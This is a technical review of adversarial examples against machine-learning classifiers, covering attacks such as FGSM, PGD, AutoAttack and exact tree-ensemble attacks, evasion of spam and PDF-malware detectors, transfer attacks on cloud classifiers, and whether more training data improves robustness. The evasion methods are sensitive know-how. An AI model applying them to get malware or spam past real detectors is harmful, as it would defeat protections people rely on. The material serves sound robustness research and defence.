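# Adversarial examples in machine-learning classifiers and the amount of training data

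## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. In the usual illustration, a network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have made such inputs for spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and image classifiers. Because classifiers learn from examples, they may fail because they have seen too few, and a large enough dataset might fix the problem. Testing this idea requires specifying exactly what the attacker may do and how to establish that no attack exists.

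### Two kinds of error

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a label. In MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, d is 784, one number for the brightness of each pixel. In CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck, d is 3,072. Theorists model the data as pairs (x, y), an input with its correct label, drawn from a probability distribution D. A learning algorithm receives n such pairs, the training set, and adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to fit them. The test set is a second batch of pairs from D, kept out of the fitting and used to estimate how well the classifier does on new inputs.

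Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two error rates, with P for probability over draws from D:

standard error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

robust error = P( some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ y )

The perturbation set B(x) contains every version of x that the attacker may give to the classifier. It includes the unaltered x, so robust error is never below standard error. Standard accuracy (also called clean accuracy) is one minus standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

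Usually B(x) consists of all inputs within some distance ε of x, where ε is the perturbation budget and distance is measured with a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker may change every pixel, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, customary ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file). Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

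The definition assumes that y stays the right answer everywhere in B(x). With a large enough ε, an attacker could redraw a 3 as a 7. The assumption can fail even at ε = 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate from a small test with human viewers that about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels.

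A classifier f can have a standard error close to zero and a robust error close to 100%. Standard error is the probability that f misclassifies a random input, and robust error is the probability that a random input lies within ε of one that f misclassifies. The region of misclassified inputs can be so thin that random draws almost never land in it, yet still lie within ε of nearly every input. Schmidt and colleagues therefore see no conflict between adversarial examples and good performance on a test set, as long as the adversarial examples have little total probability.

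An invented example helps explain this. Suppose the first coordinate of x is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 further coordinates hold pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect classifier would use only the first coordinate. Suppose that a learner, working from a finite sample, also adds or subtracts 0.003 times each noise coordinate and takes the sign of the total. The noise typically contributes about 0.3 (0.003 times the square root of 10,000), so it overturns the correct answer on roughly one in 2,300 unmodified inputs, an error rate of 0.04%.

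Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.1, a tenth of the noise already there. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel and move the sum by about 0.03. But the attacker chooses the direction of each change according to the sign of its weight, so the 10,000 small effects add up to 3 and the answer flips on almost every input. The correct label is still clear, because the first coordinate has moved from 1 to 0.9 at worst.

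### From spam filters to deep networks

Research on adversarial examples is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade and more, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004. These filters were linear, which means they gave each word in a message a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could misspell incriminating words or add innocent ones, and could keep the message readable by starting with the words that had the largest weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied what happens when spammers insert or append words typical of legitimate mail. Before 2010, designers were already building filters that spread the weight more evenly over the vocabulary, so that spammers had to change more words.

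Many people then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files on a nonlinear support vector machine (a classifier that scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples). Biggio and Roli recount that the pair's most aggressive attack on the detector succeeded with 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov credited the nonlinearity, but the success rate was low because the attack was poorly suited to classifiers that weren't linear.

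*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published 2013, online copy dated 2017) treated evasion as the optimisation problem of making the classifier's score for "malicious" as low as possible while staying within a set distance of the original file. The algorithm computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input, takes a small step to lower the score, and projects the point back whenever the step exceeds the distance limit. In a PDF file, an attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any. Even so, adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine.

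Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came upon the same phenomenon from another side and gave adversarial examples their name. They were studying what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

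They solved this approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the changes it made were almost invisible. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers had expected large changes to the background or the object's shape. An MNIST network with a test error of 1.54% dropped to 0% accuracy on its own training images under distortions that averaged 0.065 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

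In one of their experiments, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network also caused errors in the second, an effect called transfer. At their minimal distortion, which averaged 0.06, they caused 5.9% error in the second network, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the average distortion was increased to 0.1, they caused 43% error, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. This means that part of the weakness comes from something the two samples share, rather than from quirks of one sample. It doesn't show that the weakness would remain with more data, since each network was trained on only 30,000 images.

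### Following the gradient

The L-BFGS search was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training drives down; it is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Training uses the gradient of L with respect to the parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This is one number per pixel: its sign gives the direction in which a change to that pixel raises the loss, and its size gives the rate. For a small change δ,

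L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can set each coordinate of δ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. The right-hand side is then largest when every coordinate goes all the way in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible perturbation, and the attacker used it in the invented example above. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear method, to tell 3s from 7s, and a perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The loss surface of a deep network curves, so the formula only approximates the worst perturbation, but it is often good enough. At the same ε, a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

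*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, stresses that the aim of FGSM was speed and that nobody should expect the best perturbation from it. The obvious repair is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this repair in a form called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a random starting point x₀ in B(x) and then repeats

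xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π projects back into B(x). For the ℓ∞ norm that just means clipping: any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted one. If the classifier still answers correctly after the last step, the attacker can start again from another random point. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. The 2013 attack on PDF files was already a procedure of this kind, as Biggio and Roli point out.

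The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within B(x), and PGD could get stuck at one well below the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

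All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the model and watch its answers or build a substitute model and rely on transfer. (Decision trees and other models without usable gradients call for similar detours.)

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD can perform poorly because of the step size and loss function chosen for it. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, causes a worse problem. Its gradient is a sum of terms that all shrink towards zero as the network's probability for the correct label approaches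 1, and ordinary computer arithmetic eventually rounds them to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probabilities to 0 and 1, so the gradient vanishes and PGD can no longer use it to change the input.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best value so far has stopped improving, then resumes from the best point found. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that Croce and Hein devised. This loss divides the correct class's lead over a rival by a gap among the highest scores, so rescaling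 the scores does not change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers on defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. AutoAttack has since become the common measure of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

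### What a failed attack proves

Under robust error, a classifier counts as vulnerable at x if even one image in B(x) fools it, so showing that it is safe there means ruling out every point in B(x). Even if an attacker could only change each number of a CIFAR-10 image by exactly +ε or −ε, there would be 2 to the power 3,072 candidates. No one can find the worst one efficiently in typical settings, so an attack gives only a lower bound on the true risk, as *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) notes. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, which a later attack may lower. The figures below show this bound falling for networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack.

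| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% |

The last row comes from Croce and Hein, whose copies of the two networks had a clean accuracy lower by a fraction of a point. The conjecture about PGD held up well for these networks, since four more elaborate attacks lowered accuracy by less than two further points. It failed badly for others. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's collection kept an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% under the version with Croce and Hein's own loss. Its designers had reported 31.4%. Another defence kept 20.44% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and 32.34% under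 the best of the gradient attacks. When an attack without gradients beats those that use them, the defence has probably made the gradients unreliable without removing the adversarial examples.

Biggio and colleagues had met the same problem in 2013. Their neural networks at first looked much safer than their support vector machines, because the score was so flat over large regions that gradient descent stopped almost at once. It continued when they added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known legitimate ones. Weak tests can also produce impossible figures. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, although an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Testing only by transfer also makes a model look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network in the table kept 86.0% accuracy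 against PGD examples made for an ordinarily trained copy of itself.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, known as certified robustness, that no change within the budget alters a given prediction. Croce and Hein cite a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% for one MNIST network. AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two figures. At the time of their study, nothing comparable existed for CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

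### Training against attacks

Ordinary training fits a classifier to unaltered examples by minimising the average loss. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ).

Each training round runs PGD against the current network (the inner maximum), then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the resulting images (the outer minimum). The choice of inner attack strongly affects which attacks the network can resist. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples, which cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle FGSM and have no resistance to PGD. Stronger inner attacks require more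 compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the customary ten PGD steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### Four questions about more data

"Would more data help?" can now mean several things, and a yes to one of them is compatible with a no to another.

One question is whether a classifier trained in the ordinary way, on unaltered examples, becomes harder to fool as n grows. To test this, one would train networks of the same design on increasingly large samples from one source, then run the same strong attack on each at the same ε. Robust accuracy at a single ε may not be enough, because networks that all score 0% at 8/255 could still differ in how large a change they withstand. It therefore helps to test smaller values of ε as well, or to measure the average size of the smallest successful perturbation. In the invented example above,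 the classifier does become harder to fool, but slowly. Its error on unaltered examples is negligible from the start, but if the stray weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of n, as averages of noise do, it needs about seventeen times as many examples to bring its robust error at ε = 0.1 down to 1%. Classifiers trained on photographs may not behave this way.

The same experiment can come out differently under adversarial training, because the procedure aims at robustness and may be limited by the number of examples. The relevant measure is the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, with both measured under attack. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, a gap of about 50 points. On MNIST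 the gap was small. When the gap is large, more data could help considerably, and researchers can test whether it does by adding real images, or synthetic ones from a generative model, and measuring again.

Neither experiment establishes the sample complexity of robustness, which is the number of training examples that even the best method would need. If one algorithm fails with 50,000 images, a better one might succeed. A claim about all algorithms requires a proof, and a proof requires a fully specified data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues prove such a claim for a simple artificial distribution, but its relevance to real images depends on how closely they resemble that distribution.

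Some vulnerability could remain even with unlimited data, when D is fully known and there is no sampling error. The Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible standard error, might itself give a wrong answer close to many inputs. Or the budget might be large enough to move inputs of one class into the region of another, in which case no rule has a low robust error. One can calculate both effects for an artificial distribution, but nobody knows D for photographs, so the evidence has to come from extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks trained on up to 100 million synthetic images, and these curves predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. That limit is for one family of networks trained in one way, and another method could have a different limit.

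## Which kinds of classifier are vulnerable

Small changes to an input fool deep networks, which get most of the attention, as well as classifiers that are much simpler or work quite differently. How the changes fool a classifier depends on how it turns numbers into a label. Comparing kinds of classifier is also relevant to the amount of training data, because adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers trained by different methods or on different data.

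### Linear models

A linear classifier for two classes gives each input number a weight and takes the sign of the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Suppose an attacker adds δᵢ to the i-th number, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The score then changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. No product can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and each one reaches that value when δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). Therefore

largest possible shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁,

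where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of w, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The attacker can flip any input whose score lies closer to zero than this. (Under an ℓ2 budget the best move is straight along w, and the shift is ε‖w‖₂.)

Goodfellow and colleagues write the shift as ε × m × d, where m is the average size of a weight, to show how the shift depends on the number of inputs, d. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and, say, m = 0.05, the attacker can move the score by 8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. Logistic regression converts a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a shift of 4.8 can reduce 99.2% confidence to 50%. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.09, since most of them cancel.

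The shift grows with d only if the weights stay the same size. Doubling a picture's resolution quadruples the number of pixels, but neighbouring pixels are mostly similar, and a learner may spread the same total weight over all of them, in which case the shift doesn't grow. Vulnerability depends on the size of the shift relative to the scores of typical inputs. Shrinking every weight by the same factor therefore doesn't help, because it shrinks those scores too.

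On MNIST, a linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Szegedy and colleagues tried to make such classifiers more robust with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Going from the weakest penalty to the strongest raised the average distortion needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but it also raised the error on unaltered test images from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that linear models face this kind of trade-off because a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't stay constant around each training example and still give different examples different labels. More training data can't remove that restriction, although it can improve the weights.

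### Support vector machines and other kernel methods

A linear support vector machine picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Its score is still linear, so the same derivation applies. Biggio and colleagues trained one on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a correctly classified 3 while limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible across the image's 784 pixels. The classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. When the researchers added a term that pulled the image towards real 7s, the result looked like a blend of the two digits, so it was no longer obvious that the correct label was still 3.

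Their attack on the PDF detector shows how simple it is to attack a linear classifier. The gradient of a linear score is the same at every point, so the algorithm kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached a cap of 100, and then moved to the next keyword. They evaded the detector almost as often when they planned the attack on a substitute, trained on just 100 files that they had labelled by querying the detector.

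Nonlinear support vector machines belong to a larger group called kernel machines, whose score is a weighted vote of the training examples:

s(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ) + b.

The kernel k measures the similarity between x and a training example xᵢ. A common choice is the Gaussian or RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which gives an example less influence the farther it is from x. An attacker changes the classification by moving x away from the examples that support its current class and towards those that count against it. Biggio and colleagues found the RBF version harder to evade than the linear one, though far from safe. At some settings, plain gradient descent got stuck in regions with no data, and evasion became much easier when the attack favoured regions with many legitimate files.

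Fading votes have a useful side effect, which is that the classifier loses confidence away from its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a related model, a shallow RBF network, on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. It misclassified 55.4% of them, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. A system that declined to answer when unsure would catch most of these errors. (FGSM takes a single step, though, and an attacker who aimed for confident mistakes might do better.)

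In the most extensive recent test, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared several kernel machines with neural networks on image datasets including CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the format of MNIST). They chose each model for its accuracy on clean data. The kernel machines were more robust than ordinarily trained networks, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy was up to 40 percentage points higher in tasks with many classes and up to 70 points higher in tasks with two. The team also ran a gradient-free attack to check that the advantage wasn't an illusion of the kind Croce and Hein exposed.

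Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest successful ℓ∞ change for each of 388 Fashion-MNIST images. The median was larger for an ordinarily trained kernel machine than for small networks adversarially trained at 8/255. They acknowledge that this does not hold on every dataset, and earlier researchers had found Gaussian support vector machines fragile, so the choice and tuning of the kernel evidently matter a lot. One variant, the recursive feature machine, learns which directions in the input are most useful for prediction. At first it was nearly as robust as the plain kernel machine, but further rounds of learning could make it less robust.

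### Decision trees and boosted ensembles

A decision tree classifies an input through a chain of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, for instance whether pixel 300 is darker than 0.4. The chain ends in a leaf that holds the prediction. A boosted ensemble adds up the numbers from the leaves an input reaches in many small trees and uses the sign of the total as its prediction. XGBoost, a popular program for building such ensembles, is a standard choice for data in tables.

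Decision trees are vulnerable even though, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, their lack of a useful gradient might suggest that they are safer than networks. A tree has no useful gradient because its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds, but an attacker only has to push features across those thresholds. If pixel 300 is 0.41 and the threshold is 0.40, lowering it by just over 0.01 sends the input down a different branch, however confident the original prediction was.

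*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes an attack on a single decision tree. The attack starts from the leaf where the input lands, climbs one level at a time, and searches the neighbouring branch for a leaf with another label. It then changes only the features tested on the way to that leaf. The method is quick, but nothing in it keeps the change small. Chen and colleagues ran it on a tree trained on medical records of diabetes, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.206, compared with a true minimum of 0.060.

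Ensembles are harder to attack, because a change that helps in one tree may hurt in another. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the exact minimum by writing the attack as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every test in the ensemble becomes a variable that equals 1 if the altered input passes and 0 if it fails. The constraints do three jobs:

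- They keep the answers consistent, since a feature below 0.3 is also below 0.5.
- They select one leaf in each tree, in line with those answers.
- They require the selected leaves to add up to the wrong sign.

The solver then minimises the distance from the original input. This works because the smallest change that crosses a threshold stops just beyond it, so the minimum distance depends only on which thresholds the input crosses. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, but their solver worked on an ensemble of 1,000 trees.

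Measurements of robustness depend heavily on whether the search for adversarial examples is exact. Chen and colleagues used a black-box method that needs no gradients to attack an XGBoost ensemble trained to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST. The changes it found averaged 0.168 in the ℓ∞ norm, while the smallest changes that would fool the model averaged 0.064. The black-box attack therefore overstated the model's robustness by a factor of more than two and a half.

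Chen and colleagues then changed how trees choose their tests. The usual training procedure tries every feature j and threshold η and keeps the pair with the highest score S, which measures how well the split separates the classes. Their robust version keeps the pair whose score is highest after an attacker has done as much damage as possible:

choose j and η to maximise the minimum of S over all changes of at most ε.

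Only examples whose feature j lies within ε of η can change sides. With k such examples, there are 2ᵏ ways to assign them, which is too many to check. For boosted trees, the algorithm therefore tries only four: leave them all in place, move them all left, move them all right, or switch each to the opposite side. It takes the lowest of the four scores.

In an illustration with ten points, a split on one feature classifies 80% correctly, but every point lies so close to the threshold that an attacker can reduce the accuracy to zero. A split on another feature classifies only 70% correctly but keeps that accuracy whatever the attacker does. Ordinary training picks the 80% split, while robust training picks the 70% one. The feature used by the 80% split is a simple example of a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

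The results below give the average change the black-box attack needed to fool each boosted ensemble. The attack may not find the smallest change that works, so these averages are upper bounds on the true minimum.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
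| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| webspam (web pages) | 300,000 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 59,535 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 10,500,000 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |

On the two image datasets, the robust models lost no accuracy (some of the other robust models needed deeper trees). On cod-rna, accuracy fell by 8.5 points and robustness improved very little. HIGGS has by far the most training examples, yet its ordinary ensemble is the easiest to fool. This isn't a fair test of whether more data helps, because the datasets differ in much besides size, and an accuracy of 76% suggests that the two HIGGS classes overlap. Still, ten million examples did not by themselves keep typical inputs far from the decision boundary.

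Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier tried something closer to adversarial training. In each round of boosting, they added newly attacked copies of the training images, more than 11 million in all, with up to 28 pixels changed by any amount. The resulting ensemble was much harder to fool by changing a few pixels but easier to fool by making small changes to many pixels, so the extra examples helped only against the kind of change they contained. Chen and colleagues suspect that the method also suffers because trees built in the first rounds stay in the ensemble without being trained on the later attacks.

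More recent work suggests that classifiers for tabular data are vulnerable too. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) tests an attacker who sees only a model's final decisions, and reports success rates often above 95% across classical models, ensembles and transformers. These rates are harder to interpret than those for images, because a table that mixes incomes, ages and categories has no customary ε, and nobody can check by eye whether the right answer has changed.

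A tree ensemble can do very well on accidental corruption and badly against an attacker. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models that must cope with failing sensors, the tree ensemble XGBoost had the best average rank on one of the two main measures, ahead of every neural network, without any special protection. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared XGBoost with TabPFN, a pre-trained transformer for tables, on 49 datasets. TabPFN led by 0.026 on clean data and by 0.014 to 0.046 under eight kinds of interference, so it kept its lead without showing much extra resistance. Judging by their labels, however, most of these tests tampered with the training data or transformed whole features, rather than altering one input to cross a decision boundary.

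### Nearest-neighbour rules

The nearest-neighbour rule stores the training set and gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. To fool it, an attacker moves the input until an example from another class is closer than any from its own. The move can be much shorter than the distance to either. Suppose the closest example of the right class, a, is at distance r, and the closest of a wrong class, b, is at distance R. The boundary between them is the plane halfway from a to b, and the input's distance from that plane is

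(R² − r²) / (2‖a − b‖).

If r = 5, R = 6, and a and b are 7 units apart, this comes to 11/14, or about 0.8. So an input can be at least 5 units from every training example and yet, if no other example interferes, less than 1 unit from a change of label. In high-dimensional data, many stored examples lie at nearly equal distances from a new input, which makes R² − r² small. Extra training data helps where it lowers r faster than R, which depends on how far apart the classes are.

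The nearest-neighbour rule has no gradient, since the label jumps when the nearest example changes. Papernot and colleagues therefore replace the single nearest neighbour with an average over all training examples, weighted by exp(−distance²). This average changes smoothly with the input, so they can apply FGSM to it and then use the altered image against the original rule.

### Deep networks of different designs

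Unlike a linear model, a deep network can in principle represent a function that stays constant around every training example, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not require this. They tested several remedies on MNIST with ε = 0.25. An average of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, still had an error of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. A classifier built on a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, had an error of 97.5%.

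In another experiment, they trained a network on images with random noise of up to ±0.25 added to every pixel, which gave it an unlimited supply of new training examples from inside the perturbation set. Its error under FGSM was 90.4%, or 86.2% when the training noise moved every pixel by the full 0.25 in a random direction. Training without noise had given an error of 89.4%. Random noise has almost no component along the direction an attacker would choose, so the network learned almost nothing about it.

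Many deep networks are made up of linear pieces, each valid in a small region of the input space, although FGSM treats deep networks as if they were linear throughout. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of these regions.

Vision transformers are the main change in image classifiers since those early tests. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Early reports suggested that transformers were harder to fool, but *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes many of these reports to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks.

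A 2021 study by Bai and colleagues removed most of these differences. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they matched a transformer (DeiT-S) with a convolutional network of similar capacity (ResNet-50) and trained both with the same recipe. The two models were then indistinguishable in robustness under PGD and AutoAttack. The transformer kept an advantage on unusual but natural images, which is a separate ability. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study that also found no dependable advantage for ordinarily trained transformers under attack.

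### Which families resist best at equal accuracy

Comparisons of robustness between families mean little if one family is more accurate than the others, so Kantchelian and colleagues tuned every nonlinear model until it misclassified only 0.20% to 0.25% of MNIST 2s and 6s. They then took 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model, under four measures of distance. Boosted trees and random forests (ensembles that average many independently grown trees) were the easiest to fool under all four measures, easier even than the linear models, which misclassified 1.5% of unaltered images. The support vector machine with an RBF kernel was the hardest to fool, and a neural network with three hidden layers was in between.

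The attacks in this comparison weren't equally strong. The exact solver found the smallest change for the trees, but it didn't work for the neural network or the RBF machine, where gradient descent gave only an upper bound. Some of those two models' lead over the trees may come from the weaker attack. But the solver also worked for a fifth nonlinear model, a shallow network made of 60 linear pieces, which was about as robust as the deeper network. So the trees were less robust than at least one nonlinear model of the same accuracy.

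Yadav and colleagues' results support ranking kernel machines high in robustness on a wider range of images, but they tested no trees. Together, the two studies suggest that with ordinary training, kernel machines are the most robust, followed by neural networks and then tree ensembles, though the evidence for ranking trees last comes from a single pair of digits. Training can also matter as much as the type of model. On the same two digits, Chen and colleagues' robust splits raised the exact minimum change needed to make boosted trees misclassify an image from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%.

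### Transfer between families

Papernot and colleagues tested whether an adversarial example made for one kind of classifier also works on other kinds. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour rule on the same 50,000 MNIST images, attacked each one, and tested the altered images on the other four. They also tested an ensemble in which the five models voted.

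The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of logistic regression's adversarial examples, the highest reported rate between two different families. The decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the same images. The deep network had the lowest rate, 0.82%, and its error never exceeded 38.27% on any set of altered images. The voting ensemble's error was higher, at up to 44.14%.

These figures are an imperfect measure of the families' resistance, because the attack on the decision tree changed images by only 1.05% on average, against 11.5% for the others, and could not be tuned to match. Images made for the tree therefore had much less chance of fooling other classifiers. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a later paper, reports that adversarial examples also transfer poorly between two kinds of deep network, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

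When an adversarial example transfers from one classifier to another, both often give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier images altered to fool a maxout network. When both classifiers were wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time. This suggests that the two had learned similar weights for the same patterns.

Transfer also makes black-box attacks possible with few queries. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google, which used undisclosed methods to train classifiers that were about 92% accurate. With 800 queries to each service, the researchers trained a logistic regression model to imitate its answers, then used the imitation to generate adversarial images at ε = 0.3. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these images and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's documentation later revealed that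 its service also used logistic regression, which helps to explain the higher figure.

### Classifiers trained on separate data

All five families in that comparison learned from the same images, so they could in theory have learned the same chance patterns. Training the classifiers on separate samples is a stricter test. The earlier invented classifier with 10,000 noise coordinates was vulnerable only because chance patterns in its sample had given those coordinates small stray weights. A second classifier trained on an independent sample would give them different weights, so an attack built for the first would act as random noise on the second and move its score by about 0.03 instead of 3. If chance sampling were the only cause of adversarial examples, they would hardly transfer between classifiers with separate training sets.

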